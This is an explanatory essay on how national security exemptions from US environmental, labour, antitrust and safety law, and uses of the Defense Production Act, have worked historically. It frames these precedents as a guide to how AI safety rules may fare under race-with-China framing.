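# National security exemptions from domestic law and what they predict for AI safety rules

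## What is a national security exemption, and how does one work?

A national security exemption is a legal provision or decision that excuses someone from a rule on the ground that obeying it would harm national security or defence. The government often exempts itself. For example, an air base keeps information secret that a waste law might otherwise make it disclose, or a border project goes ahead without an environmental study. Exemptions can also benefit private companies and whole industries. In the United States, they appear in labour, competition, procurement, environmental and safety law, and no single statute governs them all.

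In *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, gave two reasons for letting officials set rules aside. A general law sometimes fits a particular situation badly, and an emergency can make compliance impossible. ACUS also warned that an agency may be biased, or appear so, when it excuses some parties and not others. Security exemptions raise a further problem, because the facts behind them may be secret and the people who judge those facts may work for the organisation that wants the exemption. How such exemptions have worked in the past matters now because legislators are writing safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) while officials describe AI as a race with China.

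### The legal forms

A carve-out is an exclusion written into the law itself, so it applies without any later decision. The Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge federal agencies in court, excludes military authority exercised "in the field in time of war" or in occupied territory. *Wars, Walls, and Wrecked Ecosystems* (Walker, 2021), a student law-review survey of these provisions, calls that exclusion narrow and rarely invoked. Congress can also add a carve-out to an old law. In 2002 it told the Interior Department to write regulations allowing the armed forces to harm protected migratory birds incidentally during training, and it exempted the forces outright until the regulations were ready. The regulations were not ready until February 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008).

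A waiver takes effect only when an official decides to grant it. Congress gives the official the power to set a rule aside in a particular case or class of cases, usually after making a finding, which is a formal determination that some legal test is met. Most federal pollution statutes contain such a power for government facilities.

Some laws let the government command industry. The main American example is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct, fund and coordinate private companies for national defence. The president can use it without naming any rule to set aside; the government's order replaces decisions that companies would otherwise make. In August 2026 the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) applied the Act to scrap containing critical minerals, such as used rare-earth magnets, because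 reliance on imports threatened supply.

A blanket authority to waive any law that stands in the way of a project is much broader. In 1996 Congress allowed the attorney general to waive two environmental statutes to build border barriers quickly. In 2005 it extended the power, which had since passed to the secretary of homeland security, to "all legal requirements". The Department of Homeland Security's *Determination Pursuant to Section 102* (2026), issued in May for part of the Texas border, set aside more than thirty laws, including the Administrative Procedure Act, for building and maintaining barriers and roads there. The waiver took effect on publication, and in June the department had to publish it again because the first notice had described the wrong project area.

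Finally, officials can leave a rule on the books and stop applying it. ACUS treats non-enforcement separately from waivers, because a waiver excuses conduct in advance, while a decision not to bring a case comes after the violation. President Trump openly stopped applying a rule in February 2025, when he issued *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (White House, 2025). He ordered the attorney general to open no new cases under the 1977 law against bribing foreign officials for 180 days, barring individual exceptions. He said national security depends in substantial part on American companies "gaining strategic business advantages". An agency can also stop enforcing a rule quietly, without any order, by moving its staff elsewhere or letting cases lapse and publishing nothing.

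### Four features for comparing them

Two exemptions with the same stated purpose can differ greatly in who decides, what finding the law requires, how long they last and who can review them.

| Provision | Who decides | Finding required | How long it lasts | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Procedure Act carve-out | Congress, in advance | None | Until Congress amends the Act | Courts, on whether the conduct fits the wording |
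| Solid Waste Disposal Act exemption | President | "Paramount interest of the United States" | Up to one year, renewable | Congress receives a yearly report |
| Border construction waiver | Secretary of homeland security | Necessary for "expeditious construction" | No set limit | District courts, on constitutional claims only |
| Foreign bribery enforcement pause | President, through the attorney general | None set by the bribery law | 180 days, extendable by another 180 | The order gives nobody a right to sue on it |

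A statute sometimes authorizes one body to grant exemptions but lets another official make the decision. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, a committee grants exemptions, but it must grant one if the secretary of defense finds it necessary for national security (Congressional Research Service, *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws*, 2002).

The findings required for an exemption vary by statute. Despite the talk of security around it, the border statute requires only a finding that a waiver is necessary to build quickly. The pollution statutes mostly require a finding that an exemption is in the "paramount interest of the United States", and a few refer to national security or national defence. In its 2008 survey, the Congressional Research Service observed that none of these statutes gives criteria for deciding whether an activity meets the threshold.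 President Carter tried to narrow the test in his *Memorandum for the Heads of Executive Departments and Agencies*, which limited exemptions to national security and "extraordinary cases" of paramount interest. But that was one president's policy, and the word "extraordinary" does not appear in the solid waste exemption.

A finding can therefore be very short. In *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force’s Jet Fighter Training Operations*, Trump (2026) exempted training flights in three states from most water pollution rules for a year. He declared the exemption to be in the country's paramount interest but gave no reasons. A separate White House press document, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Presidential Determination to Support U.S. Air Force* (2026), gave the reasons, describing the rules as obstacles to critical training.

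The border waiver differs most from the other exemptions in how long it lasts and how courts can review it. Challengers have sixty days to sue, may raise only constitutional claims, and, if they lose in a district court, can ask only the Supreme Court to hear an appeal. By October 2023, secretaries had used the power more than thirty times and rescinded one waiver, and every constitutional challenge had failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Barriers Along the U.S. Border* (2023). Even where the law allows a court challenge, judges often show deference, giving weight to the executive's judgement instead of deciding the question afresh.

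### One exemption from request to expiry

The Solid Waste Disposal Act shows how an exemption ordinarily works. It requires every federal agency that runs a waste site or produces waste to obey federal, state and local waste rules "in the same manner, and to the same extent" as anyone else, including rules on permits and fines (OpenJurist, *42 USC 6961*). The president may exempt an executive-branch waste facility from such a requirement.

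The White House's *Executive Order 12088* (1978) sets out the procedure for requesting an exemption. The head of the agency that wants relief recommends an exemption to the president through the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. The administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) states whether he agrees and why. The budget director then has sixty days from receiving those views to advise the president. The EPA comes closest to being an outside regulator, a body with authority over safety that does not answer to the organisation it checks, but it can only advise. The order gives the public no part in the process and creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

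Next the president makes the finding. Under the Act, an agency cannot cite a lack of money unless the president specifically asked Congress for the funds and Congress failed to provide them. Otherwise, the president decides what is paramount.

In September 1995 President Clinton used the power for a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, then the subject of two lawsuits. The White House's *Presidential Determination on Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location* (1995) exempted the site from any waste rule that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorised people, and left every other legal requirement in place. Clinton also directed the Air Force to publish the determination, which the waste statute does not require.

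Congress does not have to approve exemptions, but the statute requires a report to Congress each January that lists those granted in the previous calendar year and the reason for each. The report can be short. In the three-paragraph *Message to the Congress on the United States Air Force Operating Location*, Bush (2003) notified Congress that he had exempted Groom Lake the previous September because disclosing classified information about the site would harm national security.

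The one-year limit is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power or exemption on a set date unless someone renews it. If the president does nothing, the full rule applies again. But the president can make a new determination, and the Act doesn't limit how many. The White House granted the Groom Lake exemption again in 1996, Bush granted it in 2002, and the White House issued it once more in 2003, still citing the same two lawsuits. The yearly limit forces someone to sign again, but the text barely changes, so it is harder to tell whether anyone reconsiders the exemption.

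The border waiver of May 2026 included this same Solid Waste Disposal Act. A cabinet secretary set aside the whole Act with no paramount-interest finding and no end date, but only for building barriers and roads in that stretch of Texas.

### Securitisation theory

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School of international relations set out a theory of why the word "security" loosens rules. They argue that calling something a security issue is an act as well as a description. E-International Relations quotes their comparison with making a bet or a promise: "by saying the words, something is done".

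In E-International Relations' summary, securitisation begins when someone with standing, typically a political leader, presents a problem as a threat to the existence of something people value, such as the nation. This "securitising move" succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. The issue then rises above normal politics, and leaders can break procedures that would otherwise bind them. Members of the Copenhagen School saw securitisation as a failure to handle a problem by normal means and did not recommend it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025) describes their worry that talk of security brings excessive responses outside legal and political constraints.

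Security framing means presenting an issue as a threat to the nation so that exceptional measures seem justified. Race framing is the version in which the claimed threat is that a rival country will get ahead unless a rule is relaxed. Trump's order on foreign bribery comes close to race framing because the harm he described was lost commercial advantage rather than an attack.

The main criticism of the theory is that its audience and setting are vague. It is unclear whether Congress, the courts or the voters have to accept the claim, or whether silence counts as acceptance, so almost any outcome can fit the theory afterwards. A related objection, associated with the Paris School of security studies, is that much security policy works through bureaucratic routine, without a dramatic moment.

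The Groom Lake case supports the critics. Congress had already written the exception into the waste law, so the president could use it without persuading anyone. The theory is probably better at explaining how new exemptions get through a legislature, where an audience can refuse them, than how officials use old ones.

### Survival, erosion and the missing cases

A rule survives a security claim if it still binds the people it was meant to bind and someone still enforces it. A rule erodes when repeal, waiver, delay, narrow interpretation or lack of enforcement weakens it. It is hard to tell from the wording of the law whether a rule has survived or eroded.

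The foreign bribery law, for example, is still in force but is enforced less than it was before the pause. The pause ended after 118 days, and prosecutors won a case under the law in February 2026. Yet Just Security's *A Year Later*, by a former US coordinator on global anti-corruption who had opposed the pause from the start, reports that the accompanying review closed about half of the active investigations and that the Justice Department sections responsible cut their prosecutors. He acknowledges that some of the fall in enforcement probably reflects the pause itself. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases under the same law, brought none in 2025. *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), a review by the law firm Arnold & Porter, found no new Commission cases by mid-July 2026, though the Justice Department was still prosecuting.

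The formal exemption at Groom Lake removed very little of the base's legal duty, since it still had to handle waste properly. But outsiders who cannot see the records have little way of knowing whether it complies.

The evidence is also incomplete. The January report to Congress covers only exemptions that a president granted. A refused request leaves at most some records inside the executive branch, and an agency that complied without requesting an exemption may leave none. Even granted exemptions can stay hidden from the public. One executive order in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 3 CFR 2000 Compilation* (2000) let some exemptions run past a year with notice to only three officials, all within the executive branch. Histories built from published exemptions will tend to miss both rules that held because nobody challenged them and rules that lapsed because nobody enforced them.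 These gaps bias the histories in opposite directions, and there is no good way to measure either.

Walker found that by 2021 no president had used the Clean Water Act exemption and only Carter had used the one in the Clean Air Act, once, in 1980. Exemptions may have been rare because they were hard to seek, rather than because the military found the rules easy to live with. The Defense Department complained that seeking them case by case was onerous, given the number of exercises it runs and the short time limits, and from 2002 it asked Congress for standing carve-outs instead.

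## What happened to labour and competition law in wartime and the early Cold War?

Long before the Defense Department complained about environmental rules, governments argued that limits on working hours hindered war production. That argument can be checked by comparing a factory's output before and after its hours change. Nobody ran a comparable test for competition law, where officials postponed or dropped cases based largely on what the military departments told them.

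### Hours in British munitions factories

When war broke out in 1914, the British government suspended limits on working hours in plants producing war material. Pencavel (2014) reports in *The Productivity of Working Hours* that weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men, a few men worked more than 100 hours, and Sunday work returned. The government also lifted a ban on women's night work that it had accepted in an international convention.

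Employers applied to the Home Office for orders exempting them from the limits on working hours for women and young people. The normal legal limit for women was 60 hours a week, and a general order for munitions factories raised it to 67½. Most applicants asked for no more than 65, and many factories seldom worked the full hours allowed, according to official memoranda reprinted in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917). Employers had asked for more hours than they needed so that they could use them in an emergency.

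In September 1915 the minister of munitions set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise on fatigue and hours. Some employers told the committee that a man could work effectively for at most 48 hours a week, while others ran 15-hour days and were sure that any cut would reduce output. The committee turned to H. M. Vernon, an Oxford physiologist, who collected output figures from large munitions works where managers had changed the hours. Most of the workers were paid by the piece, and no union rules limited their output, so they had good reason to produce as much as they could.

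Vernon compared the weeks before Christmas 1915 with a period of shorter hours early in 1916:

| Workers and task | Actual weekly hours, before and after | Change in hourly output | Change in total weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women turning fuse bodies | 68.2 to 59.7 | +23% | +8% |
| 27 men cutting threads on fuse bodies by hand | 61.5 to 55.4 | +22% | +10% |
| 9 youths cutting threads on base plugs | 68.3 to 57.0 | +42% | +19% |
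| 21 women milling screw threads by machine | 67.4 to 59.3 | +9% | −4% |
| 17 youths boring fuse caps by machine | 75.6 to 59.4 | +8% | −15% |

Vernon's most complete series covered women turning fuse bodies. He considered whether growing skill or better machines could explain their gain. In both periods, newer and more experienced women had almost the same hourly output, and the machines, tools and alloy had not changed. In an earlier comparison, women on shorter hours produced 18% more an hour than a group on long hours. The difference disappeared when both groups worked the same long hours.

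But shorter hours did not always raise output. The youths boring fuse caps spent most of their time watching a machine, so they tired slowly, and production fell 15% when their hours were cut. Vernon concluded that output peaked at 56 hours a week or fewer for men on the heaviest work, but perhaps at 70 or more for those on the lightest. His figures covered only workers strong enough to stay in the job, and he thought the best peacetime hours would be considerably shorter.

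Pencavel later reanalysed 122 weekly observations that Vernon had collected on four groups of workers. Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that it rose more slowly, peaking at about 63 hours. Output at 70 hours differed little from output at 56. For the same weekly total, working on Sunday cut output by about 10%, so a six-day week of 48 hours produced slightly more than a seven-day week of 70. The sample is small and leaves out people who had fallen ill from overwork, which probably makes long hours look less harmful than they were.

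In January 1916, before Vernon's report appeared, the committee had recommended that men average no more than 65 to 67 hours a week and that women return to 60 as soon as practicable. It also thought the government might have to restrict hours at all the munitions firms it controlled, because competition made it hard for one employer to cut hours alone. In August 1916, Christopher Addison told the House of Commons that women at the Vickers works in Erith would keep their two-shift system but work 57 hours a week by day or 54 by night (Hansard, 1916). The Home Office put the committee's recommendations into a general order the following month.

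Britain began restoring limits about two years into the four-year war. In its final report, issued in April 1918, the committee called for even shorter hours. After the war, a 48-hour week became standard in Britain, though mostly through collective agreements rather than legislation. In April 1940, the home secretary told Parliament that the committee's successor, the Industrial Health Research Board, was still operating (Hansard, 1940).

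### Overtime and child labour in the United States

On 7 April 1917, the day after the United States declared war on Germany, the Council of National Defense asked the Labor Department to publish the British findings. President Woodrow Wilson suspended the government's own eight-hour rule anyway. *Executive Order 2605* (1917) lifted it for War Department construction that the secretary of war judged important for national defence. The order had no end date and ran for "the pending emergency or until further orders".

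Congress allowed the eight-hour limit to be suspended only if contractors paid at least time and a half after eight hours. Wilson quoted this requirement in *Executive Order 2705* (1917), which extended the suspension to the Bureau of Standards. Congress took the same approach in 1940, when it lifted the absolute eight-hour limit on federal work but kept premium pay.

The suspension also outlasted the Second World War. In October 1947 President Truman replaced a 1942 order with *Executive Order 9898*, which let the secretaries of the Army and the Air Force suspend the limit when they found this essential to supply, construction or international commitments. The affected workers still received time and a half as compensation.

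The war helped to restore a child labour rule that the Supreme Court had struck down. A federal law in force from September 1917 barred firms' products from interstate commerce if their factories employed children under fourteen or worked those of fourteen and fifteen more than eight hours a day. In June 1918, in *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, the Court ruled five to four that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not extend this far, as ABA Journal's *June 3, 1918* recounts.

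About a month later the War Labor Policies Board, which represented the government's production and purchasing departments, directed that every federal contract include the same standards. Julia Lathrop, chief of the federal Children's Bureau, printed the clause in *Children's Bureau and Child Labor* in October 1918. It covered direct and indirect employment on the contract and made compliance "of the essence", meaning an essential term of the contract. The government could require this because it was setting terms for its own purchases rather than regulating all manufacturers.

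Lathrop argued that protecting children was "essential to real war winning" and that the country had learned this from Europe. Her office had started reviewing the warring countries' documents on child welfare immediately after the United States declared war (Children's Bureau, 1917). The clause left a large gap, since a mill with no federal contract could still employ children. *No Child Labor in Government Work*, a newspaper report, said that according to Owen Lovejoy of the National Child Labor Committee, a campaigning group, many children had already returned to the mills after the ruling. Lovejoy hoped the contract rule would lead to a new national law. Congress passed one in 1919, based on its power to tax, but the Supreme Court struck that down as well in 1922.

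### State labour waivers, 1941 to 1945

During the Second World War, many of the relaxations of labour law came from the states. The New York State Archives' *War Emergency Dispensation Committee* documents New York's well. In 1941 Governor Herbert Lehman authorised the state's industrial commissioner to relax limits on long hours, night shifts and seven-day weeks. The legislature approved the procedure only in January 1942, when it also validated the decisions already made.

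Each manufacturer had to apply separately. Officials inspected the workplace before deciding whether to grant a dispensation, and each dispensation lasted six months. In 1943 the legislature opened the scheme to essential civilian industries.

New York's War Emergency Act originally barred any exemption for workers under eighteen, as did Louisiana's equivalent, according to *1942 child labor* (2013), a wartime text reposted on a blog. New York later weakened this protection by amending its law to allow exemptions for sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds. A committee of two labour leaders, two industrialists and a legislator handled these exemptions and kept some limits: ten hours a day, fifty hours a week, no seven-day weeks and no work past midnight.

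Some changes to child labour rules had little to do with war production. One state lowered the minimum age for setting pins in bowling alleys from eighteen to sixteen, and two relaxed their standards for children in public performances. General labour shortages probably explain these changes better than military need does.

New York ended all dispensations for minors on 1 September 1945 and the rest on 31 October. They had been granted for six-month terms on separate applications, so no industry had a standing exemption to defend. Economic conditions also favoured restoring the peacetime rules, because millions of soldiers were coming home and the labour shortage that had justified the relaxations was about to end. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Thirty-Third Annual Report of the Secretary of Labor* (1945), Frances Perkins called for an end to every wartime relaxation of child-labour law,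 in a passage about encouraging young people to return to school during the unemployment she expected after the war.

In December 1944 the Women's Bureau (1945) was still recording many wartime changes to state laws on women's employment, so New York's record doesn't show that every state did the same.

By then the military had accepted much of the British committee's case. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Thirty-First Annual Report of the Secretary of Labor* (1944) reproduces a joint policy statement from the Army, the Navy, the War Production Board and other agencies. The agencies still wanted plants to run around the clock, seven days a week, but with a weekly day off for each worker. For most industrial work, they considered an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week best for sustained output. They complained that some plants were using heavy overtime pay to lure workers from each other. Premium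 pay evidently did not always discourage long hours where employers competed for scarce labour.

This was guidance, so a plant that ignored it broke no law. It also shows the limits of protecting workers with arguments about output. The agencies accepted 40 hours as the peacetime standard but wanted 48 in wartime, because the extra eight hours still produced more. That reasoning would not have protected Vernon's youths at the boring machines. Officials who want production have a reason to keep a safety or labour rule that raises it, but supporters of a rule that lowers it need some other argument. In both wars, limits set for the worker's own sake were the first to be relaxed.

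### Antitrust cases postponed

Officials could not defend antitrust prosecutions on the same ground. A trial takes managers and engineers away from their work immediately, but any benefit from lower prices or new suppliers may take years.

On 20 March 1942 President Roosevelt approved an arrangement among the Justice, War and Navy departments. If the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy concluded that an antitrust investigation or trial would seriously interfere with war production, the attorney general would defer it. He could appeal to the president, but otherwise the military department's judgement prevailed. A deferral did not clear the company, because the secretary had judged only the effect on production. In October 1942 Congress suspended the time limit for antitrust prosecutions, which kept postponed cases from expiring.

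Courts applied competition law to General Electric in two cases after the war, but years late. In the first, prosecutors had accused the company of conspiring with the German firm Krupp to control the price of tungsten carbide, a very hard material used in cutting tools. The case went to trial only in 1947, and in 1948 a judge convicted General Electric and imposed modest fines. In the second, a civil suit over light bulbs that the Justice Department had filed in 1941, a court ruled in 1949 that the company had monopolised the industry, but in 1953 it declined to break the company up. The delay meant that no court ruled on the practices during the largest procurement programme in American history.

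Officials tested the claim that trials would delay war production much less thoroughly than the British committee had tested long hours. The department that wanted the goods also decided whether a trial would delay them. It had little reason to consider the harm from leaving a cartel alone, even though a cartel can itself hold back war production by restricting supply or raising prices. Congress separately gave officials the power to shield approved industry agreements from antitrust law, and a version of that power survives in the Defense Production Act.

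### Oil and telephones

President Truman at first wanted to prosecute in the oil-cartel case. He ordered a criminal inquiry in 1952, after Federal Trade Commission staff had described agreements among the largest international oil companies to divide markets and control prices. The State, Defense and Interior departments objected that charges would damage companies on which the West relied for Middle Eastern oil, when Iran had already nationalised its industry. Justice Department lawyers replied that private control of the world's oil was itself a danger to national security.

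In January 1953, days before he left office, Truman ended the criminal inquiry and told the department to bring a civil case instead. Leonard Emmerglick, one of the lawyers on the case, later testified that Truman attributed the decision to national security advice from General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The government sued five American companies that April. The next year the Eisenhower administration cleared the same five to join a consortium producing Iranian oil, which undercut the government's case because it was about joint control of oil. Three companies eventually accepted limited settlements, and the government dropped its case against the other two in 1968.

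The telephone company AT&T is a closer comparison, because the Defense Department made much the same plea for it twice. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. That year AT&T also agreed, at President Truman's request, to manage the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general, urging him to settle without a separation because he said separating the companies would harm national defence. A House subcommittee later found that AT&T had supplied the draft of the letter.

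In the settlement of January 1956, the government gave up its main demand and let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to stay out of most unregulated businesses and license its existing patents, most of them free of charge, to other American firms. The patent terms were valuable to other manufacturers.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the trial opened in January 1981. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked the Justice Department to drop the case, arguing that the armed forces depended on a single integrated network. William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, refused. In September Judge Harold Greene denied AT&T's request to dismiss the case, and in January 1982 the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies. The separation took effect on 1 January 1984.

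Who controlled the case explains the different result better than a milder threat does, since the Reagan administration was expanding the armed forces and regarded the Soviet danger as acute. In the 1950s Attorney General Herbert Brownell was willing to settle, and no judge had heard the evidence at trial. In 1981 the attorney general and his deputy both stepped aside because of conflicts of interest, leaving the decision to Baxter, and Reagan did not overrule him. Greene had also heard months of testimony and had refused to suspend the trial while the administration sought legislation. Commercial conditions had changed too, as rivals such as MCI were already selling long-distance service and wanted fair access to AT&T's local lines. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

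The 1982 settlement also addressed the military's concern more narrowly, by requiring the separated local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergency communications. The Defense Department kept the coordination it said it needed, even though AT&T lost the monopoly that the department had argued was necessary for it.

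## What can the Defense Production Act override, and how has it been used?

Most of the federal government's wartime powers over industry lapsed after 1945. When the Korean War began in June 1950, President Truman asked for new ones, and that September Congress passed the Defense Production Act, modelled on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. Three of its seven original titles survive. They let the government override private contracts and protect companies from some antitrust and liability claims. They contain no general power to suspend safety or environmental law, though meatpacking companies got some of the effect of such a suspension in 2020.

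### Priority orders and allocation

Title I lets the president require a company to accept a defence order it is capable of filling, and to fill it before its other orders. If a factory has promised parts to an airline and a priority order for missile parts arrives, the airline waits. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) describes two priority ratings. A "DO" order goes ahead of every unrated order, and a "DX" order, which officials reserve for a few programmes, goes ahead of a DO order. The Defense Department puts a rating in nearly all its eligible contracts, so most priority orders are routine.

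The power does not cover employment contracts, and the president cannot use it to control wages or prices unless Congress passes a joint resolution. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written after the defense secretary threatened to use Title I against that AI company, reports a dispute over whether federal agencies can force a company to make a product it does not ordinarily make. Agencies have said they can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, replies that Congress would have needed to say so clearly.

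Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities across the whole market. Officials used this power in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. It went unused from the end of the Cold War until April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it to keep scarce masks and gloves from being exported. To control a civilian market in this way, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

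### Money and information

Title III lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production. Before using purchases or subsidies, the president must find that a shortfall in domestic industry threatens national defence and that industry will not fix it in time without help. Spending more than $50 million on one shortfall requires an act of Congress. But the president can waive these conditions in a national emergency, or when he decides that a shortfall would severely impair national defence. Biden used the waiver in February 2023, and Trump used it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

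Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. The Commerce Department mostly uses it to survey industries for weak points in supply. A company that refuses can be fined up to $10,000. Officials must keep most of the information they collect confidential.

### Agreements among competitors

Section 708 lets competing companies cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise punish. The president must first find a condition that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Officials then work out a voluntary agreement with the companies. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. A company later sued over what it did under the agreement can cite the agreement as a defence, but must prove that it stayed within the terms.

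This is a stronger check than the 1942 arrangement for postponing antitrust cases, which left the decision largely to the military. Officials have rarely used section 708 in recent decades. In 2023 only two agreements were in place, both to secure civilian ships for the military.

In a memorandum to the defense secretary dated 11 June 2026, Trump opened the way to agreements among munitions makers. The memorandum is quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. He used almost the exact words of the statute to find that such conditions exist, and cited limited production capacity and fragile supply chains. The Pentagon was trying to refill its stockpiles after operations against Iran.

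Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for the defence industry, said officials wanted to describe supply problems to companies and let them "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Some cooperation could well speed production. If two missile makers rely on the same small supplier of rocket motors, neither can plan well without knowing the other's orders. But the same conversations would help them fix prices or divide up contracts, and the government, usually the main customer for munitions, would pay for it.

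### Protection for companies that comply

A company that puts a defence order first may breach its contracts with other customers. Section 707 protects it from damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later finds the rule or order invalid. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered passenger jets late to Eastern Air Lines because military work took priority. Eastern won a large verdict, but a federal appeals court overturned it in 1976, holding that section 707 could cover delays caused by informal government pressure as well as by formal orders.

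Neenan and Nicastro write that section 707 gives companies no blanket immunity from claims by injured third parties. The government also does not have to cover a company's costs from such claims. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not have to reimburse two chemical companies for their share of a settlement with veterans exposed to Agent Orange, a herbicide the companies had made under orders backed by the Act.

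Section 707 does not excuse a company from workplace safety or pollution rules that it can obey while filling an order. A factory that expands with Title III money still needs its permits. The law is less clear when federal and state orders conflict directly, but if a Title I order required a plant to run and a state order required it to close, federal law would normally prevail. Meatpackers and the Trump administration came close to testing this in spring 2020.

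### The meatpacking order

By late April 2020, COVID-19 outbreaks had closed several of the country's largest meat plants, some under pressure from state or local officials. On 28 April, Trump signed an executive order finding that meat and poultry met the test for scarce and critical materials. He gave the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, the Title I powers over food and directed him to ensure that processors "continue operations consistent with the guidance" from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

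The order did not itself require any plant to operate, although news reports widely described it as an order to keep plants open. Perdue never used the Title I powers to issue an order that did. The safety condition was also weak. The guidance was only advice, such as keeping workers six feet apart where feasible, and OSHA had no binding standard for airborne infections in meat plants.

The order still had practical effects. On the day Trump signed it, the Labor Department said that, because he had invoked the Act, nobody should read the guidance as letting states or cities close plants or impose different procedures. It also said it would consider supporting employers in court if workers sued them and they had tried in good faith to follow the guidance. Perdue asked closed plants for plans to reopen, and on 8 May his department announced that fourteen were reopening.

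The order also helped companies in court. Workers at a Smithfield pork plant in Milan, Missouri, had sued for better protection, including more distance between people on the line. On 5 May, a week after the order gave the Agriculture Department new powers, a federal judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought the department and OSHA were better placed to oversee the plant.

The meat industry had helped shape the order. A House select subcommittee reported in 2022 that Tyson's lawyers had written a draft, which an industry group sent to the Agriculture Department about a week before Trump signed the final version. The subcommittee also concluded that the companies had exaggerated the risk of a meat shortage. The Meat Institute, the industry's main trade group, accused the subcommittee of relying on hindsight and selective evidence.

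Many meatpacking workers fell ill, but it is uncertain how much the order contributed. The CDC counted 16,233 cases and 86 deaths at 239 plants in 23 states by the end of May 2020. The House subcommittee later counted at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths among workers at the five largest companies between March 2020 and February 2021. Many of these people caught the virus before the order, and others would have caught it outside work. The economists Charles Taylor, Christopher Boulos and Douglas Almond compared counties with and without large livestock plants. They linked the plants to 236,000 to 310,000 cases by late July 2020, most of them probably from spread outside the plants, and found that infections slowed in counties where plants had closed temporarily. That suggests reopening plants led to more infections, though counties where plants closed may have differed in other ways.

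OSHA could still enforce the safety statute after the order. In September 2020 it proposed a fine of $13,494 for Smithfield's plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, where at least 1,294 workers had caught the virus and four had died that spring. The fine was the maximum for a single serious violation, but it was trivial for a company of Smithfield's size.

Families of workers who died sued Tyson in state courts in Iowa and Texas. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court using a law for defendants who act at a federal officer's direction, arguing that it had kept its plants running at the government's request. Two appeals courts rejected the argument. In December 2021 the Eighth Circuit held that federal officials had only encouraged Tyson to keep its Waterloo, Iowa, plant open, and noted that the events in the lawsuits came before Trump's order. In July 2022 the Fifth Circuit, which had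 ruled for McDonnell Douglas in 1976, found in the Texas cases that federal officials had never told Tyson it must stay open. The two rulings decided only which court should hear the cases, not whether Tyson was liable or what section 707 covers.

The administration's statements therefore helped the companies more with local officials than in court. They discouraged officials from closing plants, but Tyson could not claim to have acted on a binding order because Perdue never issued one.

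### How "national defense" widened

The finding that meat was essential to national defence would have been hard to make under the original 1950 Act, which defined national defence as the work of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defence. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. The definition now also covers energy production, stockpiling and space.

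Presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act for civilian needs. Officials used priority orders to get natural gas to California utilities during the 2001 power crisis and to respond to a hurricane in Puerto Rico in 2017. They used Title I of the Act at least 73 times for the COVID-19 pandemic between March 2020 and September 2021. The Biden administration also used the Act to speed up deliveries of baby formula and to fund clean energy technology.

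In 2026 the Trump administration used the Act to fund fossil fuel and power grid projects. Livingston and Cohn (2026), in *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, describe awards from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025, including up to $425 million for coal plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline that New York officials have opposed. The Department of Energy announced up to $150 million more for refineries in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Several of the announcements cited lower energy bills as well as security.

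### What Congress let expire, and what it kept

The Act has always had a sunset clause for most of its powers, but Congress has made firm use of it only once, in 1953, when it let several powers in the original 1950 law expire and renewed the rest. The president's powers to fix wages and prices and to force settlements of some labour disputes ended on 30 April, nearly three months before the Korean armistice. The powers to seize property and restrict consumer credit ended two months later.

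The powers that ended had directly affected most people's pay, shopping and borrowing, while priority orders mostly affected companies that were paid to fill them. That probably explains much of why those powers ended and priority orders continued, along with the easing of wartime inflation by 1953.

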